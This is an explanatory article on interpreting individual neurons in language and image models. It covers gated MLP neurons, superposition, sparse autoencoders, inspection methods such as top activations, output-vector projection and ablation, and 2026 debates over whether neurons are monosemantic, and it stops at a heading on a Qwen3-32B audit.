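# Inspecting individual neurons by hand, and how to check the results without benchmarks

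## What is a neuron, and why would anyone study one at a time?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. The network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers little by little to improve the outputs. Because nobody chooses them by hand, the finished network comes with no explanation of what each part does. One of the oldest ways to find out is to pick a single unit, called a neuron, and describe what the inputs that give it a large value have in common. This practice lost favour around 2023 and returned in late 2026. In both cases, the issue was whether it makes sense to describe a single neuron.

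### The arithmetic of a neuron

In the simplest networks, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which give a weighted sum of 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is also 0.666. This output is called the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero.

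Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands long, called the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks read the residual stream and add their results to it, so the stream is a running total of everything the layers have computed so far. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 442,368 of them (36 layers of 12,288 each), according to *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues experiments on single neurons.

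Each of these neurons has three lists of weights, all as long as the residual stream. Write x for the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. The activation is

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products". SiLU(z) is z × σ(z), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For large positive z the function is therefore almost equal to z. For large negative z it is almost zero, and in between it dips to about −0.28. The first factor works as a gate on the second. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists Llama and OLMo among the models with this design and Gemma among those with a close variant, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes a gate of this shape as the default in modern models.

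The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream. The third list of weights, w_down, is the neuron's output vector. It is the same for every text, and only the multiplier a varies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's running state to push its behaviour in some direction.

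Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have an activation well below zero. Suppose w_gate · x is 3, which makes the gate's value 2.86. If w_up · x is 2, the activation is 5.7; if w_up · x is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. When w_gate · x is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the same two inputs give only −0.28 and 0.28. A gated neuron can therefore fire strongly in either direction, with opposite effects on the residual stream and possibly quite different causes. Researchers call these directions the neuron's two poles and read each as a separate signal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only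 when its activation is negative, so someone who read only its highest activations would miss what the neuron does.

### Why a single neuron might mean something

A layer's activations form a list of numbers, one per neuron. We can rewrite that list in infinitely many ways without losing information, just as a surveyor can give a position in miles north and east or in miles north-east and south-east. Why, then, study the axes that correspond to neurons rather than some rotation of them?

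If the whole network were linear, the choice of axes would not matter. One could rotate the activations, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get the same outputs. The nonlinear function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have weighted sums 1 and −1, ReLU turns the pair into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead. The gate in a modern model has the same effect, since each neuron's SiLU multiplies only that neuron's w_up · x.

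Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that it matters whether a basis is privileged. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The set was about a hundred times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were entries of the MLP block's output, the vector that all the neurons of a layer jointly add to the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on those entries one by one, which the researchers hypothesize explains the gap.

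Their test used ablation, which means switching a neuron off, or replacing its activation, to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset, which is less likely to put the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Ablation is the most straightforward way to show that a neuron has an effect. In one image classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, removing a single unit that responded to snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

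A privileged basis is only a reason to start with the neurons. Although the architecture makes their axes special, training can still put several unrelated things on one axis.

### Why it might not

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called neurons polysemantic if they appear to respond to several unrelated things. One such neuron, in an image model, fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons harder to interpret, because the meanings at each end multiply. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between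 them stands for 25 possible relations.

The leading explanation has been superposition. Call a property of the input that the network represents a feature (which features a network has is itself part of the dispute). According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A small case shows how this can work. Three features share two neurons, and each feature, when present, sets the pair to its own values:

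| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Web request | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Academic citation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three rows, drawn as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. A later layer tests for a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's row and adding the products. The present feature scores 1 and the absent ones score −0.5, which a ReLU turns to zero. So two neurons can hold three features without error, provided that only one occurs at a time. If Korean text and a web request occur together, each scores 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features occur, the arrows cancel and all three score 0. The scheme works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. With thousands of neurons, there is room for vastly more directions that barely overlap.

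An inspector who hadn't seen the table would still interpret neuron 2 quite well, because its positive pole means web requests and its negative pole means citations. Neuron 1 is harder because only its positive pole has a single meaning, while its negative pole fires equally for two unrelated things. In a full-sized network in superposition, nearly every pole could be like neuron 1's negative pole.

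Polysemanticity is an observation, though, and superposition is only one possible cause of it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. The training penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens the model is guessing among. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average penalty of about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a penalty of about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron even without superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated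 may serve one computation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but expects interference between features to make it too noisy to use in the neurons as well.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing answer key

If superposition is real, the features are in the network but the neurons are the wrong place to read them. That thought led researchers to the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active features from a large learned list. In symbols,

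x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x now stands for a layer's activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction across the neurons, and each f is the strength of one feature on the present input. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the f's, which drives most of them to zero. Given enough data from the two neurons in the table above, a successful SAE would return three features. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations, and learned lists of between 512 and 131,072 features, many of them far easier to interpret than the neurons.

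However, a separate SAE must be trained for each layer one wants to read, and its reconstruction is approximate. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The method also assumes that features are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each direction has one meaning.

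To decide whether neurons or SAE features describe a network better, one might look for a benchmark, the usual way to compare methods elsewhere in machine learning. A benchmark is a fixed task with known answers, called the ground truth, and a rule that turns performance into a score. The verb test of Arora and colleagues is a benchmark because English grammar determines the right answers. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like", not "likes".

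Checking grammar tests a model's output, however, while an inspector makes claims about its insides. No answer key exists for the claim that a certain neuron responds to Korean text, or that a layer contains a particular set of 4,096 features. Nobody put the features in, so nobody has a list of them, including the company that trained the model. Bricken and colleagues report that they spent a good while looking for a number that could guide them the way test loss (a model's error on data it has not seen) guides ordinary training, and found nothing satisfactory. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, similarly replied to Bushnaq that the field did not know how to evaluate the quality of SAEs. A researcher can write an answer key, but must first decide which features the network ought to contain.

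### From neurons to learned features and back

The study of single neurons developed mostly on image models. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed starting from an arbitrary image and altering it step by step until a chosen neuron's activation was as high as possible. On a network that read handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for those in late ones. By 2020 Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and had concluded that the typical neuron was understandable, though some were polysemantic. The high point came in 2021 with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. OpenAI found *multimodal neurons* in it that responded to concepts as high-level as facial expressions and famous people, including one that responded to Spider-Man.

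Studying individual neurons worked less well in language models. Shone and Dunlap name three observations that led researchers away from it: neurons fired on many unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Work on toy models in 2022 offered superposition as an explanation, and SAEs followed in 2023 as a remedy. For about the next two years, most of the field studied learned features instead of individual neurons.

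The return to studying neurons began in November 2025 at Transluce, a research organisation, where Arora and colleagues found that, by their measure, neurons accounted for a model's behaviour as compactly as SAE features did. They presented the work at a conference the following year. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still started from the premise that neurons are polysemantic. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current language models have one main job, and that the 2020 example of superposition, which he had helped to find, was a misreading. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published the technical companion by Tigges and colleagues on November 10, and Shone and Dunlap, of the AI company Anthropic, published their two posts on November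 23. Five days later, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objecting that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons matter at a time all came from one model, and promising a labelling study to test Cammarata's claim.

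## What does a researcher do when inspecting a neuron?

An estimate such as Cammarata's, that most neurons have one main function, is based on inspecting many neurons individually. To inspect a neuron, a researcher collects inputs on which it fires, guesses what they have in common, works out how the neuron affects the model when it fires, and then tries to prove the guess wrong. Few studies take all of these steps for every neuron.

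### Choosing the neurons

To estimate what share of neurons make sense, a researcher has to sample them at random. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random neurons across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare a person's descriptions with a model's.

Other researchers have a particular behaviour in mind and search for the neurons involved. Shone and Dunlap, who wanted neurons that detect harmful text, had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick them by the passages that excite them, their existing descriptions and the words they promote. Arora and colleagues work backwards from the model's answer with gradients. In its simplest form, the calculation is

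effect ≈ (a − a₀) × ∂y/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation, a₀ is the value that would replace it in an ablation, and y is the score of interest, such as the model's preference for "like" over "likes". The derivative ∂y/∂a measures how fast y changes with a. If a is 2, a₀ is 0 and the derivative is 0.3, switching the neuron off should lower y by about 0.6. One backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all neurons at once, which is far cheaper than ablating them in turn. The estimate is only approximate because the network is not linear. And neurons that a search turns up are no guide to the typical neuron, since the search selects for the ones that look relevant.

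### Reading the inputs

Next, the inspector runs the model over a large dataset, records the neuron's activation at every token, and keeps the excerpts with the highest values, called the neuron's top-activating examples. Choi and colleagues used a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, cut into excerpts of at most 95 tokens. They highlighted the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly, because the neuron may respond to something other than the excerpt's main topic.

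One neuron in the last layer shows why the highlighting matters. Its top examples included a notice to shareholders, a Russian answer about datasets, a bug report and an Italian remark about dark matter. A describing model that saw them produced several guesses, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The guess that fitted best was word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The Italian excerpt contains "stabilito", and the bug report contains "NOTABUG".

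A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the inspector needs a second set of examples from the most negative activations. The two sets are often related. Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose positive examples mention the east coast and the eastern Sierra, while its negative examples mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

The strongest examples show only a tiny part of what a neuron does and can mislead, so a careful inspector also samples weaker activations. Cammarata reports that a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and that a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Choi and colleagues described only the strongest examples, and noted that the behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on weaker activations.

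With image models, a researcher can also make an input instead of finding one, using Erhan's method of altering an image step by step. Researchers now call this feature visualization. A photograph that excites a neuron contains many things, any of which might be responsible, but everything in a synthesised image is there because it made the neuron fire more. This is harder with text because a token can't be changed slightly, so researchers studying language models write texts to excite the neuron, or have a model write them.

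### Reading what the neuron adds

The inputs are only half of a neuron. The other half is its output vector, w_down, and an inspector can translate this into words. At the end of a language model, every token t in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, u_t, and the model scores t as the next token by multiplying u_t with the residual stream. Leaving aside a final rescaling, a neuron with activation a therefore changes the score of t directly by

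a × (u_t · w_down)

The researcher ranks the whole vocabulary by u_t · w_down. The neuron promotes the words at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. When a is negative, these effects reverse.

This works best in late layers. In earlier ones, most of a neuron's effect may pass through the layers in between, which the formula ignores. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number in an early state of the model would alter each number in a later state. The table differs from text to text, so the J-lens uses its average over many token positions, J. The quantity to rank becomes u_t · (J w_down). Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain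 in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters.

The inspector can also follow the weights to other neurons. When neuron i fires, it adds a_i × w_down,i to the residual stream, which changes the gate input of a later neuron j by about a_i × (w_gate,j · w_down,i), again ignoring the rescaling. If the dot product is 0.5 and neuron i has an activation of 4, the later neuron's gate input rises by 2. Replacing w_gate,j with w_up,j gives the effect on the later neuron's other factor. This calculation covers only direct connections at one token, but attention can also carry the signal to other tokens. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons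 drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and they define its role by these connections more than by the topics of the texts.

### Trying to break the guess

Suppose a neuron's top examples all come from articles on chess openings. The neuron may respond to chess, to openings in chess, to board games, or to the notation for moves. An inspector can distinguish between these guesses by writing a few short texts, such as a chess endgame, a game of draughts, a chess opening described in plain words, and a string of moves with no mention of chess. It helps to write down beforehand which texts should make the neuron fire. The inspector can then change one word at a time in a text that makes it fire to see which words the response depends on.

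Ablation tests the other half of the guess. If the neuron promotes a certain word, switching the neuron off should make that word less likely. It makes sense to write the description only after this test, usually as a phrase or a sentence for each pole.

### The curve detectors

The classic case is a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued that each of them detects curves of one orientation. They split this into four claims. Curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. They have no meaningful second function. And together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments:

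1. Images synthesised to excite the neurons always came out as curves, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images.
2. Photographs that excited a neuron strongly contained curves of the expected orientation. For one neuron, 3b:379, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He had sampled them evenly from different ranges of activation, and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation, and images with no curve. The four groups fell into clearly different ranges.
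3. Simple drawings of curves worked as well. The best ones raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. Angles excited the neurons less, but more and more as the researchers rounded the corner.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, this neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation began.
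5. The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves. The neurons take their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of a curve.
6. Later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
7. The researchers built curve detectors of their own, setting every weight by hand according to their account of the method. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that the artificial neurons respond much like the natural ones over a range of sizes and orientations.

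The seventh argument is the hardest to explain away because a wrong account of how the neurons work could fit a set of photographs by luck, but someone following it would be unlikely to build a working copy of the neurons.

Photographs were the most ambiguous evidence. Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so an inspector could have taken it for a clock detector. To rule this out, the researchers split the neuron's weighted sum into the contribution from each neuron in the previous layer, which is that neuron's activation times the connecting weight. They then turned these contributions back into a picture, which showed that 3b:379 had responded to the clock's curved outline.

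Testing for a second function was harder still. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases were images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. The researchers argued that weak firings should count for less because they pass on less to the rest of the network. They weighted each range of activation by its size times its frequency, so that one firing at 500 counts as much as a hundred at 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Some evidence supports this. The pictures of contributions revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and after hundreds of images he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. But 45% is a lot to attribute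 to errors and noise, and the claim that the neurons do nothing else remains the weakest of the four. Olah and colleagues accept that some other input might make them fire, provided it is rare or has a weaker effect.

These neurons were also an easy case. The researchers chose them partly because artificial curves are simple to draw and because only a few layers separate the neurons from the pixels. Even so, the work took months instead of the week they had expected. A neuron near the end of a language model has dozens of layers before it, and an experimenter has no property like orientation to vary gradually.

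### The neuron that adds "John"

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how the steps fit together in a language model. It is neuron 2,760 in layer 28, labeled L28 n2760, and it fires for both the password cracker and the Gospel author.

An inspector who looked only at the inputs would see computer security and scripture, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automated description of when it activates, from the database of Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention John. This is probably because such descriptions summarise the text on which a neuron fires, while "John" is the word that comes next. Cammarata describes a similar case, in which he found on inspection that his Titanic neuron was often firing just before the word "boat". Its functions had seemed unrelated because his tool considered only the preceding text.

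The output vector shows what the two cases have in common, provided that the inspector gets the sign right. This neuron fires strongly only at its negative pole, so it adds a multiple of −w_down, and "John" is among the words that −w_down promotes. Someone who ranked the vocabulary by w_down would find "John" near the bottom of the list, among the words the neuron appears to suppress.

The researcher now guesses that the neuron promotes "John" as the next word. They can test this with prompts that call for a different John, such as the Beatle who was married to Yoko Ono, and with near misses that call for another name, such as the author of the third Gospel (Luke) or a rival password cracker (Hashcat). If the guess is right and complete, the neuron should fire for the Beatle but not for the others. If it also fires for Luke, part of its function relates to the Gospels. If it doesn't fire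 for the Beatle, it promotes "John" for only some Johns, and the description should name them.

When ablating the neuron, the inspector should measure how far the probability of "John" falls rather than look for a wrong answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it.

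An inspector could count this neuron as having two jobs, based on what makes it fire, or one, based on what it adds. Inspectors who count differently will report different shares of readable neurons even if they agree on every observation.

### Who does the work

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons, in 32 layers of 14,336. At five minutes each, one person would need about 38,000 hours to read them all, or 19 years of full-time work. The annotator who described 100 neurons for Choi and colleagues was a little faster, at 3.6 minutes per neuron, and tried about three drafts for each. But the annotator had the top examples ready in advance, read only one pole of each neuron, and ran no experiments on the model. Reading both poles of every neuron at that speed would take about 55,000 hours.

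For this reason, models now write most descriptions. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. EleutherAI, a research group, tried having the describing model follow a procedure modelled on a human inspector's. The model listed up to five interesting tokens, noted what the examples shared, listed the tokens that the neuron promotes, and only then wrote the explanation. Choi and colleagues had a model write 25 candidate descriptions for each pole and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. They also tried asking the model for explicit reasoning, but this produced worse descriptions by their measure, perhaps because the candidates became less varied and choosing among them helped less.

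Choi and colleagues described both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,000 in all. Three quarters of this paid for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to read some 51 billion tokens and write candidate descriptions, and the rest paid for choosing among them. This covers only the first part of an inspection. The describing model is given only a fixed set of top examples, and it doesn't write test inputs, follow weights or ablate anything. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions cover what a neuron represents, not how Llama uses it.

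Research agents, which are language models that can run code and plan experiments, have begun to take over these later steps. The agents of Tigges and colleagues experiment on a neuron before they describe it, and texts written from their descriptions can excite the neuron more than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. Cammarata also writes about running experiments "at agentic scale".

The work left for people is mostly deciding which neurons are worth inspecting, how weak an activation still counts, and when two responses are similar enough to treat as one. These choices affect the results. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons he finds to have a single job changes with the cutoff for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". People also have to check the agents' work, and at this scale they can check only a small sample.

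Anyone can try the first steps in a browser. Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope has a page for each neuron of several language models, showing the texts that activate it most. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* offers a similar viewer for a larger model. Neuronpedia is a bigger site that also hosts an interactive version of Ayonrinde and Lindsey's lens, though *ConceptTracer* (2026) notes that the site centres on features learned by sparse autoencoders rather than on neurons. Goodfire published a neuron atlas with the paper by Tigges and colleagues, and Cammarata has put a retrained InceptionV1 online, where readers can browse it neuron by neuron. A viewer saves the work of collecting examples, but its builder has already chosen the dataset and which part of the activation range to show.

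## What has inspection found, and why have the verdicts changed?

Researchers who inspected neurons between 2020 and 2023 reported that some neurons in image models, and nearly all of those in language models, made no sense on their own. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had taken part in much of that work, reported that roughly nine in ten neurons do make sense on their own. Both times, an inspector, human or machine, looked at what makes a neuron fire and tried to describe it. But the networks, the tools and the rules for calling a neuron readable had all changed, so the two findings contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

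### The verdicts of 2020 to 2023

The best-known unreadable neuron is 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains the curve detectors. It fires for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to each of these separately, and denied outright that it responds to anything they have in common. The images they synthesised to excite the neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This seemed strong evidence, since the procedure adds something to an image only if it makes the neuron fire more.

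They also thought they had seen how such neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car neuron, which takes its input from detectors for wheels, windows and other parts. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, rather than feeding a better car neuron. Olah and colleagues thought this saved space, because the layer didn't need a neuron just for cars. For example, a car might raise three dog neurons to 0.4 each, while any one kind of dog raises only one of them, to 1. A later neuron that adds the three activations and subtracts 1 gets 0.2 for the car and 0 for the dog, so it can still tell them apart. This circuit was the original example of superposition.

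InceptionV1 was at least partly readable. The language models of 2023 looked much worse. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons from their one-layer model alongside features from a sparse autoencoder, without telling the rater which was which. The rubric had four parts:

- up to 3 points for the rater's confidence in an explanation;
- up to 5 for how consistently the activating texts fitted it;
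- up to 3 for how well the promoted words fitted it;
- up to 3 for how specific it was.

The rater scored 412 ranges of activation, taken from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median learned feature scored 12. Bricken and colleagues drew the examples evenly from weak to strong activations, because many neurons appear to have a single meaning when an inspector sees only their top examples.

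The same year, OpenAI tested how well GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 predicted their activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata, who started the project, says this was its most generous measure. The same post mentions a study of the Pythia language models in which many neurons were polysemantic but small combinations of them picked out concepts cleanly, as expected under superposition. The post concludes that every serious attempt to interpret the neurons of realistic models has found polysemantic ones.

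### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Cammarata now believes that 4e:55 detects a V shape, which both a cat's face and the front of a car contain. A Chinese news report, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how he reached this view. He changed how he synthesised images so that their activations stayed close to those that real photographs produce. He also looked at which images suppress the neuron most. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the neuron never outputs a negative number, but its weighted sum can still fall far below zero. V-shaped things such as the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat excited the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

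On this account, the whiskers and fur in the synthesised images from 2020 were a by-product of the method. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so a procedure that maximises a neuron's activation will tend to add animal features, whether or not they matter much to the neuron in photographs. This weakens the argument from synthesised images but doesn't quite refute it. The fur may really have made the neuron fire more, but only in a picture unlike any the network is given in use.

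The flames and the fireboat are better evidence, because one would predict them from a V detector but not from a neuron for cats and cars. But V shapes are common in photographs, so an inspector looking for them will find many. Researchers answered a similar doubt about the curve detectors with plain drawings of curves. The equivalent test for 4e:55 would use drawings of a bare V, together with cat faces whose outlines have been rounded off. The furry legs, which do not appear among Leiphone's examples, also need an explanation.

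### The car among the dogs

For the superposition reading of the car circuit to hold, neurons after the dog neurons must add up the scattered pieces and recover the car, like the neuron in the example that subtracts 1. Cammarata objects that "nothing reads that combination". He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team used software agents to investigate the car signal in the supposed dog neurons. The agents traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and found that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. They had seemed to detect dogs because the training set has far more dogs than cars, so image synthesis drifted towards dogs and stayed there. The signal for a car seen from the front passes through these neurons to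 later ones for both cars and dogs.

The two readings are similar. In both, a car excites the "dog" neurons, which excite car neurons further on. They differ in whether the activation signals to the later neurons that the object is a car or that it faces the camera. Showing the network other symmetrical things from the front, such as an owl or a grandfather clock, could distinguish the two readings. If the neurons also fire for those, they have a single meaning, which the researchers of 2020 had no word for.

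One result from the same network supports the opposite conclusion. *Curve Detectors* claimed in 2020 that the curve neurons together cover every orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found learned features for curves at orientations that the individual neurons did not cover. It also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. A widely used copy of InceptionV1 had slight errors in a normalisation step that significantly changed its behaviour, so the study corrected them to match the network used in 2020.

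Cammarata himself extracted such features with sparse autoencoders, and Leiphone reports that they responded several times more broadly than the neurons did. Leiphone infers that the features may be artefacts of the method. But an artefact would be unlikely to fall exactly where the family of curve detectors has a gap. The two findings can both hold if some of a layer's features lie on single neurons and others are spread across several, in which case a network could be mostly, but not entirely, readable neuron by neuron.

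### Retraining the network

Reinterpreting two famous examples, a neuron and a circuit, doesn't explain why so much of InceptionV1's later part was unreadable. The researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made those layers look less interpretable than they were. He retrained the network with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

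This experiment comes closer to isolating a cause than anything else in the essay. When he retrains the original architecture, the deep layers are still messy even though he now has better tools, so the architecture must account for part of the difference. The new network is no larger than the old one, so extra size does not explain why it is readable.

He also compared versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300, and they stayed broadly readable. A small network might have a single neuron for all cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition, as he understands it, predicts instead that a network that runs out of neurons should start to use the same neuron for unrelated things.

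The most extreme version of this test was on layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors. According to Leiphone, Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so no information can bypass it. All ten neurons were readable, and each responded to a wider range of features than the original neurons did. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten detectors for separate orientations. Two others together replaced a larger set of circle detectors.

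This is weaker evidence against superposition than it might seem, because superposition is supposed to work only for sparse features, and curves are not sparse. The curve detector 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases. If all 480 neurons fired that often, about 53 would be active at any moment, far too many for ten neurons to represent distinctly through superposition. Someone who believes in superposition could therefore also have expected broad categories in this layer. A harder test would compress a layer whose features are numerous and rare. Language has many such features, since most names and facts are absent from most texts.

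### "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself"

Some neurons do respond to things that seem unrelated, and Cammarata has an alternative explanation for most of them, which he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron in training extends from what it already detects to something related, and then to something related to that. His example is a language model neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains "iy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

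An inspector who examines this neuron only at the end of training sees it respond to a letter pair and a phrase about home repairs, and may well call it polysemantic. The connection is obvious only to someone who knows about the middle step. Leiphone describes a longer chain in an image model, where a neuron for rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

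Superposition and recursive generalization differ on which meanings should share a neuron. Under superposition, the network is only saving space, so any two things that seldom occur together can share a neuron, and knowing one meaning tells an inspector almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, neurons grow by extension, so their meanings should be neighbours and should appear in a particular order. An inspector can check the order by saving copies of the network during training and testing the neuron in each. For the "iy" neuron, "diy" ought to appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata says the idea first appeared in a little-read part of OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, before he had watched neurons grow. He says it now holds wherever he has looked, including in the least readable neurons he could find in the retrained original InceptionV1, which had extended too far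 into neighbouring meanings.

The explanation can fit anything, because enough steps can connect rapeseed to broccoli, and probably to unrelated topics such as tax law. A chain that an inspector makes up after seeing both ends is therefore weak evidence, while a chain observed during training is much stronger. It would be stronger still if someone predicted the next branch before it appeared.

Even when a neuron's development makes sense, the neuron can be hard to use. Someone who sees the "iy" neuron fire and wants to know whether the model is representing home repairs still has to find out which of the neuron's branches made it fire. Recursive generalization makes this easier, because the possible causes are related and a person can list them, but it does not give every neuron a single meaning.

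### The audit of Qwen3-32B

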